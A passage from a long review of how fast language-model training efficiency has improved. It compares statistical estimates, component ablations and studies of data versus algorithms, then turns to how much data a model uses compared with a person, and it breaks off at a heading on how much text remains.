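Estimating k requires sets of models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Enough data was available for only three sets, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier, which implies that training efficiency grew about 6-fold a year. But using Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, and including statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. The estimate is so sensitive to k for two reasons. If k is lower, compute explains less of the past improvement, so Δb is larger,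 and each unit of Δb also corresponds to more compute.

Scher considers twelve models too few to support the estimate and prefers the line method from Ho and colleagues' appendix, which gave about 10-fold a year. The objection is reasonable, but the appendix figures range from 2-fold to 400-fold, so neither approach gives a precise rate. According to Epoch AI, another statistical study, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker in 2025, found 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40.

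Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use the largest of these datasets in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, with 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They use MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their regression separates the effect of compute from progress shared by the whole field, lasting differences between developers, and factors specific to each model. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between the first and last periods in their data. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year. The gain on competition mathematics was 11-fold over the same time.

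Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute any model needed to reach a fixed, low score. Among major developers, this fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold, or roughly 60-fold a year. The same dataset can thus give a rate near the bottom or top of the published range, depending on whether the researcher follows the whole field or only the models that needed the least compute.

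### The cost of running a model

Prices provide separate evidence, because developers who keep their training compute secret still publish what they charge. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from competition and part from cheaper chips. They looked only at open models to remove the effect of competition, then divided by the fall in hardware prices. They attributed the remaining fall, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and produced longer reasoning.

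*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this 3-fold figure is close to the 2.7-fold figure of 2024 and to a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three don't measure the same thing, since developers sometimes use extra compute in training to make a model cheaper to run, yet the first two are often cited as if each confirmed the other.

The newest pooled estimate, published in October 2026 in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the result from Gundlach and colleagues because he is chiefly interested in the cost of running models. The rest is divided equally between the 2024 estimate for language models, an older one for image classifiers, and one that counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of training. That last estimate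 is only about 1.1-fold a year, which lowers the average. The pooled figure is also low partly because it excludes Scher's estimate and the 2025 estimate on the ECI scale.

### The estimates side by side

Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, wrote in the Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026 that training efficiency was improving about 10-fold a year, counting all training compute, including post-training. Ho called this a personal best guess that might change with the day, and gave an 80% chance that the rate lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, had no newer yearly rate in November 2026.

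Some of the ranges in the table are statistical intervals, some are personal judgments, and one is the spread across three model families.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | General ability on the ECI scale | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
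| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Scher (2025) | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60; overall judgment 20 | 2–200 (80%, judgment) |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Cost of running open models | 3 | 1.5–6.8 (90%, one benchmark) |
| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | About 3.5 | Not given |
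| Anson Ho (2026) | All training, personal judgment | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Pooled, mainly the cost of running models | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 |

### What could be wrong with the numbers

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises the most serious statistical objection. The 2024 formula treats every developer in a given year as equally good, which is false. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek about 2.3 times as much. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, so these differences can bias the estimate of progress rather than only add noise.

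If developers with better methods also train on more data, the regression attributes to the data some of what the methods achieved, and the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. The estimate can also be too high, because a company with excellent methods may be able to release the leading model after training on a modest amount of data, and have no reason to pay for more, while a rival with weaker methods compensates by training on more data.

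To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated data in which true progress was 45% a year. The regression's estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure its actual size.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 regression overstates progress. It found a β of about 0.04, whereas experiments that hold the training method fixed give about 0.37. Because the rate of progress is b divided by β, a β nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. If that error applied to the whole 2.7-fold estimate, true progress would be only about 12% a year. Anson Ho has called this potentially a devastating rebuttal. Whitfill is more cautious, since the experiments and the regression could differ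 for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the difference to the sizes of the models in its data. A rate of 12% also fits badly with other evidence. Hernandez and Brown retrained the models themselves and found 1.7-fold progress a year, and at 12% a year gpt-oss-20b would have had less than a twofold advantage over GPT-3. The objection justifies widening the interval, particularly downwards, but it is weak evidence that progress has nearly stopped.

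The line method doesn't need β, but it depends heavily on individual models. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month apart with similar ability, and GPT-5 used around a fifth of the compute. Compounded monthly for a year, that fivefold gain would be 5 to the power of 12, or about 240 million. This figure is implausible, but similar accidents can distort any line with only five or six points, though less severely. The method also favors errors that understate compute, because a model whose compute is underestimated by a factor of ten will probably become a record-holder, while an overestimated one usually drops out of the analysis. Before correcting some entries in the database, Scher got rates of around 200-fold.

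Many leading developers do not publish their training compute, so public data omits some of the most important models. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first. If it also used less compute, Grok 3 should not have been the starting point of a trend line. Estimates based on public data therefore measure progress partly from models whose compute happens to be known, and some of these were unusually inefficient.

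Benchmarks, by contrast, bias the estimates upwards. Developers train for popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a recent small model can match an older large one on the benchmark and still be worse at most other things. Scher's index also includes tasks that require using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Anson Ho would lower the estimates only slightly for this reason, because skills learned for a benchmark carry over to other tasks to some extent.

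The largest gap is post-training, which none of the estimates captures fully and most of the compute figures leave out. Scher thinks it took less than 10% of pretraining compute for the great majority of the models, with Grok 4 an exception. As developers spend more on it, leaving it out will make newer models look as if they took less compute to train than they did. But a study of pretraining alone, like the 2024 one, also misses the improvements from post-training. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained roughly tenfold in efficiency on science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has informally put the gain from post-training at 3-fold a year, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by 3-fold for pretraining gives 9, close to Ho's guess of 10, but the post-training figure is itself little more than a guess.

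*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are hard to reconcile with very fast progress. The researchers used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate a boundary, the score that a strong model can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted it to earlier models and tested it on later ones. The boundary hardly moved on four of six benchmarks, but it kept advancing on mathematics. If the compute needed for every ability had been falling tenfold a year, later models should have exceeded the old boundary on all six. The boundary marks a high score rather than the highest, so a few exceptionally efficient models could lie above it without shifting it, and Scher's method uses such models to set its line. Even so, the result suggests that a single yearly rate for all tasks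 is too simple, and that mathematics has improved faster than most.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher's 16-fold to 60-fold is a rate of catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach an ability falls once some model has reached it. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, beyond what those models gain from more compute. Anyone with good records can measure catch-up, but measuring frontier progress requires a training run that nobody has done. To know how much the methods of 2026 add to the best model of 2026, one would need to train a model of the same size with the methods of 2023.

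Catch-up is likely to be faster. The first model to reach an ability can generate training data for the smaller ones that follow, and rivals can see from its existence that the goal is achievable. Its developer also had less reason to economize, since being first was worth the expense. Catch-up is the right rate for estimating how soon many more people can train the kind of model that already beats the median adult on short tasks, and for regulators who limit training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can keep control of advanced AI, therefore gives a catch-up range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and warns that a dangerous model might eventually fit on hardware too small to monitor.

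Compute has mattered more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in the first period of their data, Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, GPT-4.5. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two, which alone was enough to account for the whole improvement in score. They attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to scale. But their data ends in March 2025 and includes few of the reasoning models that have set most records since.

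Progress at the frontier has sped up since those models appeared. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their version of the scale, but their test also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

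By a rough calculation, such a change would mean that efficiency gains rose from about 1.6-fold to about 12-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5-fold a year, which adds 0.27 units of ability a year if k is 0.168. Better methods would then account for the remaining 0.08 units a year before the break and 0.42 units a year after it. This assumes that compute grew steadily and that k did not change, and neither is certain. But it suggests that the slow estimates from data up to 2023 and Ho's guess of 10-fold for 2026 could both be about right for their own periods.

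Guesses about the frontier made before that data was available fall in between. In the 2025 LessWrong post *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli estimated a 6.3-fold gain a year from better software and a 4.5-fold gain from compute. On a logarithmic scale, software would account for 55% of progress.

No AI system yet meets the whole-job standard, so a forecast of when one will has to use a frontier rate. A tenfold efficiency gain would take about two years at 3-fold a year and one year at 10-fold. It would take less than seven months at Scher's 60-fold, but that rate describes how fast others can copy an ability after somebody has reached it.

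## Did the gains come from new algorithms, larger scale or better data?

Most of the measured gain in training efficiency probably came from better data and from a few design changes that help more as training runs grow. The many smaller inventions seem to have mattered less. Nearly all the evidence comes from small experiments scored by loss or by easy multiple-choice questions, so it applies mainly to short tasks, where AI already beats the median adult, and hardly at all to whole jobs.

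Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it is hard to see how the design changes between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 could add up to a millionfold gain in efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and training would have improved by about that much if it had become 10 times more efficient each year. Yet the two designs are similar. Both are Transformers, a type of network that relates each token directly to the tokens before it. DeepSeek-V3 calculates those relations and encodes word order differently, and it is a "mixture of experts", which routes each token through only a few of its many blocks.

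The gains are easier to explain if progress used to be slower. At 3-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency would rise about 700-fold in six years. That is still a lot to explain with a handful of adjustments to one design.

### Removing one component at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gain to particular inventions and see how much of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies they could reproduce. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

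No single component made much difference. The largest efficiency gain, 1.87-fold, came from applying normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, before each block instead of after it. AdamW, now the standard method for adjusting parameters, was 1.67 times as efficient as a simpler method. A newer way of encoding word order raised efficiency 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function raised it 1.17-fold. Switching between common schedules for shrinking the parameter adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

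The combined effect of the changes was also smaller than their separate effects implied. When the team reverted four components at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, whereas multiplying the separate results had predicted a 3.55-fold loss. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017, which processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The measured gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplication. Developers choose modern components to work with one another, so replacing just one with an older part probably reduces efficiency by more than the new part originally raised it. Multiplying the improvements reported in separate papers will therefore give too high a total.

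For changes they could not test, Gundlach's team used estimates from other studies of about 2-fold for mixture of experts, 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3-fold for better data. These brought the total to about 76-fold, which is nearly 300 times too small to account for the 22,000-fold figure.

### Gains that grow with scale

The team's explanation for most of the gap is that some inventions help more in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 20 or 30 million parameters, and fitted the best results of each type to

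L = 1.9 + A/Cᵅ

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the unpredictability of the text. The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 19% of a Transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of an LSTM's, and the curves move apart. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, which is the measurement given above. At a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much.

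Setting the two formulas equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The gain from switching to the Transformer is thus scale-dependent, while the gains from smaller changes to the Transformer since 2017 depend on scale only slightly, if at all. Reverting four of those changes lowered the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089, so the two curves are almost parallel.

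The other scale-dependent change is the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues made to Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between model size and data. The gain from the correction is

M(C) = C/C*

where C is the compute of a run that follows the older advice, and C* is the compute the better division would need to reach the same loss. Gundlach's team calculated both from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. Their equation gives a gain of almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46-fold at 10²⁵. The older advice was nearly harmless at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues tested it, and the error became expensive only as training runs grew. The gain is hypothetical to some extent, because nobody knows how many developers actually followed the advice.

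The breakdown below extends these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, each share is calculated from the logarithm of the gain.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the older division of compute | 352 | 72% |
| Corrected division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |
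| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain per year and is a factor of 6.5 below 22,000. The remainder may come from data, from inventions the team left out, or from errors in either estimate. Gundlach and colleagues give a total of 6,930 in a conference abstract for the same paper, and some commentators still cite that figure.

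Much less of this gain would have appeared without growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over the whole period was perhaps 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than chips improved in ten years. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a similar comparison using older figures from the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

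### The choice of reference model

If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on which older model researchers compare with. Suppose a developer adopts mixture-of-experts Transformers and then changes only the size of its training runs, which grows about 4-fold a year. Compared with LSTMs, the developer's methods become about 63% more efficient each year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they remain twice as efficient every year, so the rate of progress after the first year is zero. Gundlach's team calculated both rates for the same series of models. In this example, the 63% measures how quickly LSTMs fall behind as training runs grow, with no new inventions after the first year.

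Statistical studies may have mistaken some of this effect for a series of new ideas, since training compute grew over the same years. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is not convinced that the 2024 study made this mistake. Its data include many models from after 2018, with different dates and sizes, so if the later ones were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the regression should have found no progress. This argument is right in principle, but the commenter concedes that date and compute are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

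The choice of reference also matters for Ho's puzzle. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch to Transformers, the largest item in the table, explains none of the difference between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the corrected division of compute is worth about 18-fold by the equation above. Including 2-fold for mixture of experts and 1.3-fold for the smaller changes brings the total close to 50-fold. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains from mixture of experts, 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, and in both the gain grew with compute. Using these figures instead of 2-fold would raise the total to between 160-fold and 470-fold. This is not far below the 700-fold gain that a rate of 3-fold a year implies, but it is much smaller than a million-fold.

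### Small experiments and long extrapolations

The 352-fold gain from switching to Transformers, by far the largest in the table, is based on experiments with very small models. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so reaching that figure meant extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the estimated gain. When Gundlach's team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in each case, so the finding about where the gains came from is more reliable than the 3,360-fold estimate.

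The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly anyone has done so for LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The team also ran no experiments on training data or post-training, and tested no inventions from after 2023. In a comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the paper had not tested. One of the paper's authors replied that these fell outside the period it set out to explain.

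Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) made an earlier attempt to separate the two kinds of gain, using somewhat larger models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, they called an invention compute-dependent if it helps much more at high compute than at low, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. From published results, they estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. The two largest compute-independent gains were about 1.7-fold each.

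They then trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one technique at a time. Multi-query attention shares part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another, and sparse attention skips some of it. FlashAttention reorganizes the same calculation to suit the chip's memory. In the table, a value below 1 means the technique wasted compute.

| Technique | Label | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
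|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two rows fit the theory, since both techniques harmed the smaller model and did almost no harm to the larger one. The other rows fit it badly, because a compute-independent gain should stay about the same as models grow, but the combined gain fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped training long before the models had finished improving. Still, the results raise the possibility that some inventions lose their value at scale, which a researcher who tests only small models would not notice.

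### The case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that much of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms comes from data, so they should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. The main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. They have almost the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are much closer to what benchmarks test.

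Spending also suggests that better data contributed to the gains. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. They pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and build copies of websites where models can practice. On this view, newer models do better on benchmarks because they have been trained intensively on similar tasks. Llama 2 probably still retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't cover that material.

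Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more. Patel and Han (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a filtered collection drawn from the whole web. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

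Better data improved training efficiency much more than better recipes did over the period, by a factor of 12 compared with 3.7. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. In terms of compute, however, the gains overlap, so the two figures are not shares of one total. If they didn't overlap, the combined gain would be 12 times 3.7, or about 44, but the 2025 recipe on 2025 data was only about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe on 2019 data.

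The result also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because little of the Pile resembles everyday multiple-choice questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured this effect. The researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to practice questions for ten benchmarks and trained more than 500 models. Models trained on the selected documents matched models trained with 2.1 times as much compute on data from a strong existing filter, or 4.7 times as much on unfiltered data. When the researchers selected documents for 39 other benchmarks instead, the resulting models still matched or beat those trained with the existing filter on the original ten. So some of the gain is general, but the models trained on data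 selected for the original ten benchmarks scored high on those and were weaker elsewhere.

Gains from filtering may shrink as models grow. In the same study, the best strategy kept only the top 3% of the data at 10²⁰ FLOP but the top 30% at 10²³. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of about 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions of it. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, after enough passes through the data, did better on the raw sample than on any filtered version. Larger models even gained from documents with shuffled words, presumably because the words that occur together in a document still carry information.

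Developers are far from the point where filtering stops helping at full scale. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on 240 trillion tokens of raw web text could overtake training on text selected by one standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 100,000 times the compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP run. Their experiments covered only which web pages to keep, so they don't show whether the expert-written and synthetic data that Millidge emphasizes becomes less valuable with scale.

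Patel and Han add, in favor of algorithms, that many inventions matter because they make very large runs possible, by keeping training stable or by fitting the work into the memory of thousands of chips. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure this benefit, since a run of that size works without those inventions.

### Five kinds of progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, divides the gains more finely. Byrnes has no experience training language models and asked readers for corrections, several of which led to the second version of the post.

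Byrnes thinks better core learning algorithms, such as network designs and methods for adjusting parameters, have improved training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the Transformer itself and the corrected division of compute. It includes up to 3-fold from mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold from the small changes that Gundlach's team tested, and 2-fold from others that they didn't. Byrnes puts inventions that let models handle long texts in a separate category, and considers them important but can't quantify their effect.

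The next category is optimization for particular hardware, where gains are limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Most of this work only offsets the new delays that larger clusters of chips create. One commenter collected published figures showing that large training runs used 30% of their chips' peak speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in later years, a less than twofold improvement. The fourth category is data, which includes distillation. The last contains changes such as training models to reason at length or to follow human preferences, which Byrnes does not treat as efficiency gains.

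Another commenter objected to that last exclusion, arguing that the compute-equivalent gain can be measured because a small model trained to reason can match a larger one without such training. The commenter also pointed out that algorithms generate synthetic data, and that practice problems for reinforcement learning were of little use until reinforcement learning worked on language models. Both points seem right, so the line between data and algorithms, which was clear enough for filtered web pages in 2019, now depends partly on how one chooses to classify the gains.

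Byrnes tests the division on nanochat, an open-source project by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI. By Karpathy's estimate, training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, for 32 chips running for a week at $8 per chip-hour. In early 2026, nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours on a machine with eight chips, at a cost of $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, which means that it halved every nine months. Byrnes suggests this split:

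600 = 6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8

Cheaper hardware accounts for the factor of 6, estimated from a trend of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year. Core learning algorithms account for the factor of 5, and optimization for the hardware accounts for the 2.5. The factor of 8 comes from better data, since nanochat trained on selected educational pages instead of pages Reddit users had linked to.

Only the 5-fold and 8-fold gains count as training efficiency in the strict sense, because they lower the number of FLOP needed for a given score. Together they come to 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, and data accounts for a little over half of that on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes guessed the split to fit the total and did not check it in detail, but Patel and Han measured fairly similar gains over nearly the same period, 3.7-fold for recipes and 12-fold for data. A small direct test came later, in March 2026, when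 nanochat's contributors switched to a different dataset and the training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

### Racing on fixed data

Public speedruns show how much algorithms can speed up training when the data is fixed. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set loss on a fixed dataset as fast as they can. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the 2024 starting point took 45 minutes on eight H100 chips. Contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. A researcher's post on Backlist (2026) gives a record of 77.34 seconds in June 2026. That is a 35-fold gain in about two years without better data, far more than the 30% a year that Byrnes estimates.

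The contest exaggerates the pace, though. The 2024 baseline reproduced a model from 2019, so contestants could apply years of existing ideas in a few months. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, a 35-fold gain is about 1.7-fold a year. Contestants can also cut their times by using the chips better, and Byrnes mentions that one record fell by 9% when a contestant updated a software library. They tune everything for one small model, so some of their tricks may fail on others. Progress has also become harder on at least one part of the contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that AI agents made about 10,000 attempts to improve the training method and reduced the number of steps by 2%, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930.

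### Weighing the explanations

Ho concludes that data and scale-dependent improvements both matter, and doubts that either can account for the whole gain. Models improved a great deal in 2025 while training compute hardly grew, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. But some studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, which is harder to explain by better data. Ho's 2024 paper attributed most of the gain to more efficient use of data, but Ho now gives this result little weight because small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse it.

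The two explanations mostly address different measurements, so they conflict less than they seem to. Gundlach's team tried to explain falling loss on ordinary text. Data chosen to resemble exam questions does little to improve a model's predictions of ordinary text, so scale and the Transformer contributed most on that measure. Millidge, and Patel and Han, discuss benchmark scores, which such data improves a lot. The explanations also cover different years. The switch to Transformers was over by 2019, and data and post-training probably account for a larger share of progress in more recent periods.

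None of this evidence suggests that algorithms would keep improving at a fixed yearly rate regardless of what happened to compute and data. If the largest training runs stopped growing, developers would keep the scale-dependent gains they already have, but those gains would stop increasing. Further progress would have to come from better data, better post-training or new designs, and the last design to improve efficiency more than a hundredfold appeared in 2017.

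## Is the existing data enough?

Existing data was enough to take AI systems past the median adult on short tasks. It is much less certain to be enough for whole jobs, because workers rarely write down how they do their work. Developers could use up the public supply of good text within a few years. They have several ways to get more out of that text, but no method yet lets a model learn from as little data as a person does.

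### A person's data and a model's

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that comes to 210 million words, or roughly 200 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 165,000 times as many. Patel estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the ratio ranges from about 50,000 to a million or more. The model's training data is also richer than most people's conversation, since *DeepSeek-V4* describes a corpus that particularly emphasizes scientific papers and technical reports.

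Patel considers this poor sample efficiency the central gap between AI and people. He thinks developers have mostly made up for it with broader and better data, and that it isn't clear models now learn much more from each example. Post-training has the same problem. AI companies hire specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task.

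He also points out that freely available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy data, but not training tricks, by querying a public model, so he infers that data drives most progress. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because training tricks also spread through published papers and staff who change employers.

### Is the comparison fair?

A fair count of the data behind human learning might include what evolution built into the brain. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, against terabytes for a frontier model, though three billion base pairs at two bits each take up only about 0.75 gigabytes. Evolution therefore can't have stored anything like the contents of trillions of tokens, but it could have found a very good way of learning, which takes far less space. That would explain why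 people learn so efficiently, but it wouldn't make current models any more efficient. In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu draws the hopeful conclusion that human learning proves that a better combination of algorithm, objective and network design exists.

The count of 200 million also leaves out everything people see and feel. Epoch AI treats one second of video as about 30 tokens, so 18 years of waking life would come to about 11 billion. Patel allows for tens to hundreds of billions. DeepSeek's model still used 3,000 times as much data as a person if the figure is 11 billion, and 330 times as much if it is 100 billion. Patel objects that people born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent. This suggests that most of those billions of tokens are unnecessary, though it doesn't prove that the senses teach nothing, since blind people still learn about space and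 objects by touch.

Larger models learn more from each token, which raises the hope of closing the gap by adding parameters. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues shows how little this would achieve. With the best division of compute and equal exponents, the loss from limited model size, A/Nᵅ, is the same as the loss from limited data, B/Dᵝ. An infinitely large model would have no loss of the first kind, so the second could double without making the model worse. If β is 0.35, the data could then shrink by a factor of

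2^(1/0.35) ≈ 7

Patel gets about 10 with slightly different constants. Even this may be too generous, because the formula treats the penalty for limited data as constant. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes on small fixed datasets and found that the penalty grows with model size, so extra parameters help less when data is scarce.

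A better reply is that models also learn from their prompts. Someone can give a model the manual for an unfamiliar program and immediately ask it to use the program. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calls this much more sample-efficient and flexible than training from scratch. It is also closer to how a new employee learns, since new employees already have an education. At Patel's rate, a prompt of a million tokens holds about 400 hours of language, or 25 days of waking life. But the model loses what it learned when the prompt is gone, unless other software saves it, and a few weeks of material is not much for a job that takes years to master. Patel adds that even trained models need far more examples than an educated person to acquire a new skill permanently.

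Inefficiency matters less commercially than these ratios suggest. A person could never finish reading every public program on GitHub before writing one, but a company can pay to train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions. Patel accepts that developers can teach models common office tasks this way, but he doubts it will work for jobs that regularly bring up problems unlike anything in the training data. He includes software engineering among these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

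### How much text is left?

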